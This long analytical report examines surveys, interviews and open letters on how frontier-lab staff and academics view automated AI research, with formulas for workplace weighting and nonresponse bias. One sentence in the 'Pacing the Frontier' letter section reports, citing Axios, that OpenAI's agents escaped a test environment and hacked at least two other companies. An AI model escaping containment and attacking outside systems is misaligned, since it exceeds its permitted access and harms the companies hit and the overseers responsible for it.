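| AAAI, 2025 report | The AI research community | Community survey by a society | 475 | 19% |
| LEAP at launch (Murphy and colleagues), 2025 | Prominent experts in four professions | Invitations and referrals, with pay | 339 | 22% |
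| Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | 303 selected experts on AI risks | Email and social media | 76 | 8% |
| Field (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*), 2025 | Mostly NeurIPS authors, plus personal contacts | Mostly email | 111 | 16% |

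## Interviews with company researchers and open letters by company staff

Probably only a few of the industry respondents in these surveys work for frontier laboratories. This matters because one of the main reasons to expect company researchers to hold different views is their access to unreleased models, and mostly laboratory staff have that access.

An industry-wide average could hide such a difference. Suppose a survey has 100 industry respondents, ten of them from frontier laboratories. If 80% of those ten and 50% of the other 90 expect AI to automate AI research soon, the industry figure is 53%. If 50% of academics expect the same, the survey would show a gap of three percentage points between industry and academia, even though the gap between frontier laboratory staff and academics is 30 points.

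### Why surveys reach few laboratory staff

The laboratories employ a small part of the AI workforce. In July 2026, Andrew Trask counted about 26,000 people on LinkedIn at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Even if all of them did technical work, they would equal less than 2% of the 1.6 million technical AI professionals that interface, a think tank, tracks. The laboratories' share of AI researchers is probably higher, because many of the 1.6 million don't do research.

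Lists of authors also miss people who have stopped publishing. US payroll records show that academics who move to industry become much less likely to publish, and secrecy about the most advanced models could further reduce publication at the laboratories.

Some company staff appear on those lists as academics. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives Dawn Song's affiliation as the University of California, Berkeley. Two months earlier, Song had signed an open letter as a vice-president of AI research at Meta. A survey team that took workplaces from the paper would count Song only as an academic.

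Laboratory staff who do receive an invitation may not feel free to answer, because they might have to draw on confidential work to say what AI will soon be able to do. Almost a quarter of the first signatories of that same open letter chose to stay anonymous, even though the two companies with the most signatories had endorsed it, which is an indirect sign of caution. Caution would also help explain why laboratory staff were so hard to recruit for the LEAP forecasting panel, though so would a lack of time.

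### Interviews about AI that does AI research

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, compared laboratory researchers with academics directly. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each:

- seven researchers at frontier laboratories, defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI
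- four former researchers at those laboratories
- nine academics
- three people elsewhere in industry
- two people at non-profits

The team invited 182 people, and 25 (about 14%) took part. It found seven through papers on the subject, eight through workshops at the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences, and ten through referrals and contacts from MATS, the AI alignment training programme that funded the study. It also asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them. Recruiting this way helps collect arguments, but the resulting sample is a poor measure of how common each view is.

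To make participants more comfortable, the team removed names and employers from the transcripts and let people skip questions and review their quotes. Two earlier interview studies, by Owen and by Leibowich and co-authors, had only eight and five participants and focused on bottlenecks and forecasts.

Most of the laboratory researchers saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. One doctoral student, for example, doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field.

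Both groups had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one laboratory researcher expected gradual change rather than a sudden breakthrough. Of the 25 participants, 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those with little concern about it were mostly academics.

Participants suggested three reasons for the divide. A former laboratory researcher thought that laboratory staff had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another. Others pointed out that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a laboratory, and that laboratories have a financial reason to exaggerate what they can do. The first explanation would make laboratory staff better forecasters than academics, but the other two would not.

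Academics may also hold back, perhaps more than laboratory researchers do when the topic is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI designs ever better AI without human help. One doctoral student said that anyone who raises the idea risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Laboratory researchers said they discussed it regularly at work, with encouragement from their leaders.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

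With only seven laboratory researchers and nine academics, even a large gap between the groups could be due to chance. If six of the laboratory researchers and four of the academics had seen a clear path, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

The two groups differed in career stage as well as workplace. All seven laboratory participants were research scientists, while five of the nine academics were doctoral students. Location may matter too, since participants with ties to China, Germany and the United Kingdom described more scepticism in those countries than in Silicon Valley.

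The method of analysis could have widened the gap. Field and colleagues used Anthropic's model Claude to classify people's positions for the charts that compare groups. Their published example prompt included the kind of organisation each participant worked for. If the prompts for the other questions did too, Claude may have classified an ambiguous answer differently depending on whether it came from a laboratory or a university. Repeating the classification without that information would be an easy way to test this.

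Still, participants on both sides described the same divide between their colleagues, and those descriptions don't depend on Claude. The interviews are reasonable evidence that a difference existed in 2025, but they don't show how large it was.

### Policy preferences in the interviews

The evidence for a divide on policy is weaker. Field and colleagues asked about *red lines*, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. Participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, but the team doesn't describe this as a disagreement between laboratories and universities.

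Even supporters of limits saw practical problems. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the real danger, while a vague one is hard to enforce. One laboratory researcher thought that checking compliance would be "a nightmare". Another worried that a fixed limit would block harmless progress and look silly in hindsight.

Participants who doubted red lines often preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. According to the paper's abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency measures. Only five clearly said they preferred them to red lines, though often without being asked.

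Transparency would matter more if laboratories kept their best research systems to themselves. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, 10 expected laboratories to do this, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. The abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of all 25, which may include some of the people with mixed views.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

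An open letter can include far more laboratory staff than an interview study. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on July 28 by 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", covering both technology and governance. The employees said they were concerned that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it.

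The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reports that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The timing may have helped attract signatures. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

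SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that the letter was for employees of companies that build frontier models, including smaller ones such as Thinking Machines and Inherent. Signatories did not have to be researchers. The public list on launch day, copied in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), included a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Signatories were spread very unevenly across companies.

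| Employer | Signatories | Share of all signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Of the 1,134 signatories, 867 gave a name and 267 were anonymous. Neither the statement nor the list explains how the organisers checked where signatories worked, so outsiders have to trust the organisers about the anonymous ones. The organisers knew who was behind at least one pseudonym. According to Mowshowitz, an OpenAI employee known online as Roon told followers that they had signed with their real name and that the organisers preferred the pseudonym.

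Employers' attitudes may explain some of the differences between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so their staff could sign without contradicting management. Meta's chief scientist signed too, but on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised rival laboratories for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta's count may be lower because fewer of its staff agreed with the letter, felt comfortable signing it or heard about it in time.

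### What a signature means

The signatories made the same request but had quite different views about slowing AI down. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, might soon be urgent. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped companies would start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

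The letter's wording was mild enough for people who oppose a slowdown today to sign, so newspapers shouldn't report the number of signatures as the number of company staff who want AI development to slow down. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, considers the mild wording a strength because fewer people would have signed a stronger statement.

### From a count to a share

If the signatures are genuine, at least 1,134 people at these companies supported the request by launch day. The minimum number of researchers is lower and hard to determine, since many entries have no job title and "member of technical staff" can describe many kinds of work. By August 2 the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

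The number of signatures on an open letter doesn't show what share of staff agreed with it, because the letter records only those who signed. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter, disliked the wording or worried about their careers.

Trask tried to work out the share who signed by dividing the signatures at each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn. The result was 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These figures have several weaknesses:

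- LinkedIn relies on what people put in their profiles, and the totals include staff who do no research.
- The Google signatories include people outside DeepMind, such as a security executive at Google Cloud, but the total of 10,219 employees seems to cover DeepMind alone.
- Trask counted signatures by searching the letter's web page for company names, which could count people twice if they also left a comment. Trask's count for the three companies is 41 higher than the one in akrolsmir's copy from the same day, although new signatures could also explain that.

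A better calculation would divide the number of each company's researchers who signed by the number of researchers it employed on the same date. Even that would give only a minimum level of support. If 10% of a company's researchers signed, the share who agreed could be 10% or 90%.

The percentages are also a poor way to rank the companies. Anthropic's staff may have been keener on the request, or the letter may have circulated more widely there. Mowshowitz suspects that the organisers concentrated on senior people, so the share of well-known researchers who signed could be much higher than the share of all staff. The letter can't show whether laboratory researchers and academics disagree, because people who worked only at universities couldn't sign.

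### Earlier letters by company staff

In an earlier letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees asked their companies to reject the US Department of War's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, as Engadget reported in *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Anthropic had already refused these demands.

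The signatories wanted to show staff at each company where the others stood, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating with the department, so signatories were putting pressure on their employer during a possible deal. Signing probably took more conviction than signing a statement the employer had endorsed. But as evidence, the letter has the same limitation, because nobody could sign to register disagreement.

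The petition by Google staff against Project Maven likewise showed only that opposition to the work was substantial. The 2019 survey of machine learning researchers measured the shares of respondents for and against Google's decision to drop the contract, but those respondents came from across the field, so the result doesn't show what most Google employees thought.

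## How much the mix of workplaces changes an overall result

Some surveys give separate percentages for academics and company researchers, so readers can calculate what the overall result would have been with a different mix of the two. Open letters don't allow this calculation because they show only who signed.

### The formula and two examples

Suppose a survey includes only academics and company researchers. Let *A* be the percentage of academics who agree with a statement, *I* the percentage of company researchers who agree, and *s* the share of respondents who work in industry. The overall percentage is:

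A × (1 − s) + I × s = A + s × (I − A)

If the survey includes more company researchers but each group's opinions stay the same, only *s* changes. The overall percentage therefore moves by:

change in industry share × (I − A)

In the University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 47% of academics and 43% of company researchers said AI companies should need explicit permission to train on a creator's work. With 20% of the sample in industry, the overall result is 47 − 0.2 × 4, or 46.2%. With 50% in industry, it is 45.0%, and even with no academics it would be 43%. The four-point gap between the groups has a margin of error of about four points, so the 1.2-point drop from raising the industry share from 20% to 50% could be anywhere from zero to 2.4 points.

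The mix has more effect on the question with the largest workplace gap in Pew's survey. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of company experts. Raising industry's share of the sample from 20% to 50% lowers the overall figure from 55.8% to 49.5%. Allowing for the margin of error on the gap, the drop is between about four and nine points. This could change a headline, because the share with little or no confidence falls below half once industry makes up more than 48% of the sample.

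Pew's data also provide a check on the formula. Company staff made up 24% of the university and company experts combined, so the formula gives 54.9%. McClain and colleagues report 55% for all experts. Leaving out the few respondents with other kinds of employer makes almost no difference here.

| Workplace gap | Shift if industry's share rises by 10 points | By 30 points | By 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
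| 4 points (permission to train on a creator's work) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 8 points (AI will be good for the US) | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 21 points (confidence in companies) | 2.1 | 6.3 | 10.5 |

Most of the gaps between workplaces in Pew's survey are under ten points. If a sample's share of company researchers were 30 points too low, most of the overall results would therefore be off by less than three points, which is within Pew's margin of error for its full sample.

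When a survey team hasn't published a breakdown by workplace, the formula can show how large a gap between company and academic experts it would take to change a result. Pew, for example, gave no breakdown for the 56% of experts who feared too little regulation of AI more than too much. For that figure to fall to 50% in an evenly split sample, company experts would have to be about 23 points less likely than academics to hold this view. That is slightly more than the largest gap Pew found on any question, so a majority would probably still hold it. If industry made up 68% of the sample, as it does of AI researchers in US payroll records, a gap of 14 points would be enough to bring the figure down to 50%.

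### Why medians need the individual answers

The formula works for percentages and averages but not for medians, which AI Impacts uses for many of its results. The overall median depends on the order of everyone's answers, and the medians of two groups don't show how far their answers overlap. In the invented example below, five academics and five company researchers estimate the percentage chance of some event.

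| | Academics' answers | Company researchers' answers | Median of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower answers | 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 20, 20, 20 | 5 |
| Higher answers | 5, 5, 5, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20, 50, 50 | 20 |

In both rows, the academics' median is 5% and the company researchers' median is 20%. The formula would give 12.5% for both, but the true overall median is 5% in one row and 20% in the other.

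To recalculate a median for a different mix of workplaces, an analyst has to weight each individual answer, sort the answers from lowest to highest, and add up the weights until they reach half the total. Anyone can do this with the answers that Grace and colleagues released, for questions where the files also record workplace.

A simpler solution is to publish the share of each group whose answers meet some threshold. In 2023, for example, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have an extremely bad effect on humanity in the long run. If AI Impacts published that share separately for academia and industry, the formula would apply directly to those figures.

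The forecast date for HLMI is the year in which respondents' average probability reaches 50%. The formula applies to the average probability for a given year, but not to the date itself. Suppose academics gave HLMI a 48% chance of arriving by 2047 and company researchers gave it 58%. The average would be 50% if one-fifth of the sample worked in industry and 53% if half did. In the real forecast, the probability rose by about two points a year between 2027 and 2047, so three extra points would bring the date forward by perhaps a year and a half, or somewhat more if the probability was rising more slowly by 2047.

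### Differences that weighting by workplace can't correct

Weighting by workplace assumes that the academics and company researchers who responded are each typical of their group. That assumption fails if people's opinions affect whether they respond.

Suppose a team invites 1,000 academics and 1,000 company researchers, and half of each group is worried about AI. Among academics, 20% of the worried people respond and 10% of the others do. Among company researchers, the rates are 10% and 5%. The team receives answers from 100 worried academics and 50 others, and from 50 worried company researchers and 25 others. Two-thirds of the respondents in each group are worried, so the team gets a result of 67% however it weights the groups, even though the true figure is 50%.

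Surveys of volunteering in the United States overrepresent volunteers, because people who volunteer are more willing to answer surveys. Abraham and co-authors found this in research described in the National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013). The difference exists within demographic groups as well as between them, so standard weighting doesn't remove the bias. Weighting does work when the characteristic used for the weights explains the bias. In a 2005 survey on adult education, for instance, women were more likely to respond than men, and weighting by sex corrected the bias.

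The size of the bias depends on two things:

bias = share who didn't respond × (respondents' percentage − non-respondents' percentage)

The mix formula also applies to non-response, with respondents and non-respondents as the two groups. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 15% of people with working addresses responded, and 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. If 47.8% of non-respondents would have done so, the share among everyone invited would be 49.3%, which is 8.5 points (0.85 × 10) below the survey's figure.

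Nonresponse could erase that majority more easily than a change in the mix of workplaces could. The majority would disappear if non-respondents were about nine points less likely than respondents to give such an answer. Raising industry's share of the sample from 18% to 50% would have the same effect only if company researchers were 24 points less likely than academics to give it.

A modest imbalance in who responds can produce a nine-point difference. This would happen if 17.3% of the people who saw at least a 5% chance responded, compared with 12.7% of everyone else. AI Impacts found a larger imbalance between academics and company researchers, with response rates of roughly 17% and 10%. Nobody has measured whether opinions about risk had a similar effect on who responded.

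### The widest possible range

A survey establishes very little without any assumption about the people who didn't respond. If 15% of those invited respond and 57.8% of respondents hold a view, the true figure for everyone invited could be anywhere from 8.7%, if none of the other 85% hold the view, to 93.7%, if all of them do.

The width of this range equals the share of people who didn't respond. For the London survey, which analysed answers from 4.3% of the people it invited, the range for the question about permission is roughly 2% to 98%. Inviting ten times as many people would not narrow the range if the same proportion responded.

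Assumptions about the non-respondents narrow the range considerably.

| Non-respondents giving at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome | Everyone invited |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.7% |
| 37.8% (20 points below respondents) | 40.8% |
| 47.8% (10 points below) | 49.3% |
| 57.8% (same as respondents) | 57.8% |
| 67.8% (10 points above) | 66.3% |
| 77.8% (20 points above) | 74.8% |
| 100% | 93.7% |

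For either extreme to be true, more than 15,000 nonrespondents would all have to give the same answer to a question that split the respondents 58 to 42. Many nonrespondents probably never saw the invitation or were too busy to answer, and neither reason has much to do with their opinion of AI. The middle rows are much harder to rule out.

### What other surveys show about response rates and bias

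In *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, Groves and Peytcheva (2008) combined 59 studies that measured nonresponse bias. According to the National Research Council, they found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and the size of its bias. Pew once ran the same survey two ways, with response rates of 25% and 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by four to eight points on the other seven.

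In *Against All Odds* (2025), Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska studied 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020. Response rates fell over the period, but bias didn't grow. The researchers point out that a low response rate causes no bias if people's answers are unrelated to their chance of responding. However, a low response rate does raise the maximum possible bias.

This research is reassuring but not conclusive for surveys of AI researchers. Jabkowski and colleagues measured bias only in respondents' sex, which may be a poor guide to bias in opinions about AI. Their surveys drew random samples of whole national populations, often with interviewers, whereas AI surveys are emailed to a list of authors. Pew's comparison is also limited because even its lower response rate was well above the 15% that AI Impacts achieved. If the same kinds of people were missing from Pew's two versions, with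 response rates of 25% and 50%, the results would have agreed even though both were wrong.

Researchers also disagree about how weakly response rates are linked to bias. Cornesse and Bosnjak's 2018 analysis of 69 papers, which Jabkowski and colleagues cite, found that surveys with higher response rates had less bias. *An empirical examination of the relationship between nonresponse rate and nonresponse bias* argues that most of the studies finding a weak link had methodological problems that made the link hard to isolate. A 2017 blog post, *Response Rates and Responsive Design*, quotes another analysis describing response rates as poor predictors of bias but "far from irrelevant".

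Surveys with much higher response rates than any survey of AI researchers can also be substantially biased. According to the National Research Council, a Belgian health survey with a 61% response rate gave an estimate of poor health 19% lower than the national census did. The US government expects its agencies to analyse nonresponse bias whenever a survey's response rate is likely to be below 80%.

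A difference of five or ten points between respondents and non-respondents is therefore quite possible in a survey of AI researchers, while a difference of 50 points would be extraordinary. The most direct way to measure the difference is a follow-up survey. A team could choose 300 non-respondents at random, offer them far more money or telephone them, and ask two or three of the main questions. The follow-up would need a high response rate, which makes it expensive. If only 15% answered, the team would have responses from 45 unusually persuadable people and would learn little about the other 255.

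### Which researchers the result should describe

To weight by workplace, a survey team has to decide which population the result should describe. The table shows the formula's results for three populations.

| Population | Assumed industry share | Lack confidence in companies (Pew) | Want explicit permission for training (London) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of research papers | 25% | 55% | 46% |
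| Everyone employed in AI research | 68% | 46% | 44% |
| People who build the leading models | 92% | 41% | 43% |

The choice of workplace mix hardly changes the result for the question about training data, but it changes the result for confidence in companies by 14 points, enough to affect whether a majority lacks confidence.

The assumed shares are rough. The 25% is based on computer vision authors in 2019, the 68% on US payroll records with a broad definition of industry, and the 92% on models rather than people. The National Research Council repeats a warning from US government statisticians that a sample may differ from outside figures because of different definitions, changes over time or errors in the outside figures. Weighting survey responses to match the 68% could introduce all three problems.

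All authors are the easiest population to justify, because most surveys draw on author lists and a team can look up the affiliations of everyone it invited. They are a sensible choice for a claim about what the research community thinks. A government that wants to know how the workforce would receive a new rule would do better to use all employed researchers, but weighting would then use the answers of published company researchers to represent colleagues who don't publish.

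Weighting is the wrong way to estimate the views of the people who build the leading models. With Pew's data, it would give each company answer a weight of almost four and each university answer a weight of about one-ninth. The result would depend almost entirely on about 210 company experts and have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Probably few of those experts work at frontier laboratories, so finding out what laboratory staff think requires surveying them directly.

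When there are no reliable population figures, the best substitute for weighting is to publish separate results for each type of workplace, as McClain and colleagues did for some questions. Readers can then apply whatever industry share suits their purpose. Doing this for every question would take very little work.

### Why academics and company researchers might differ

There are three main explanations for the workplace gap:

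- **Choice of employer:** people who already trust companies are more willing to work for one.
- **Influence of the employer:** company staff change their minds because of what they see at work, what their colleagues think or how they are paid.
- **Other differences:** the two groups differ in age, gender, region or field, and those differences affect their opinions.

No survey has separated the three. O'Donovan and colleagues compared sectors because they expected each sector's incentives to affect how researchers think about AI, but a single survey can't show whether the job or the opinion came first.

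The formula describes the effect of changing who is in the sample. It doesn't predict what would happen if people changed jobs, which depends on why the gap exists. If academics have less confidence in companies only because people choose employers that suit their existing views, then a move by many of them to industry would leave the field's overall opinion the same, since they would keep their doubts. If employers shape opinions, the same moves would make the field more confident in companies.

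Gender is the easiest of the other differences to check. Among Pew's experts, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life. That gap is 23 points, while the gap between workplaces is nine. In US payroll records, women make up 29% of academic AI researchers and 23% of those in industry. Under the mix formula, multiplying this six-point difference by the 23-point gap gives 1.4 points. If the gender balance in Pew's groups is similar to that in the payroll records, gender explains only one or two of the nine points.

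Gender can explain even less of the gap on confidence in companies. Even if every woman and no man lacked confidence, a six-point difference in the share of women would produce a gap of only six points, and the actual gap is 21. Field of research could matter more, because Pew's list includes ethicists and business speakers. To test these explanations together, an analyst would need the experts' individual answers to compare academics and company staff of the same gender, age, field and place of education.

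Separating choice from influence requires asking the same people before and after they take a job. Doctoral students would be the best group to follow, because most join companies when they graduate, while few established academics move to industry in any one year. The invented results below show how this would work.

| Lack confidence in companies | Later joined a company | Stayed in academia | Gap |
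|---|---|---|---|
| As students | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| Three years later | 39% | 60% | 21 points |

The 15-point gap existed before anyone changed jobs, so employers can't have caused it, unless some students had already been company interns. The other six points appeared afterwards and would be evidence of influence. Some people would drop out of such a study, but the team could use their earlier answers to check whether they had been unusual. The LEAP forecasting panel already surveys the same experts repeatedly, but with 339 members it probably has too few job changes for this purpose.

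A natural experiment would be too weak to show whether working at a large technology company changes researchers' views. Having a paper narrowly accepted at the ICLR conference raises an author's chance of working at such a company by about five percentage points. If working there changed 20% of people's minds in the same direction, the opinions of narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected authors would differ by one percentage point. Detecting that difference reliably would take almost 40,000 people in each group.

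In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about what AI will be able to do and what would follow from it, and much less about values. People can revise such predictions when they see new evidence, so working with unreleased models could plausibly change a researcher's mind. But podcast guests are a poor sample of AI researchers, and Koçak and colleagues caution that the arguments people express may not match their private reasoning.

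Company staff might share academics' doubts about companies but hesitate to admit it in a survey. A survey team could test this by giving a randomly chosen group of company staff a stronger guarantee of anonymity. If that group expressed less confidence in companies than their colleagues did, this reluctance would explain part of the 21-point gap.
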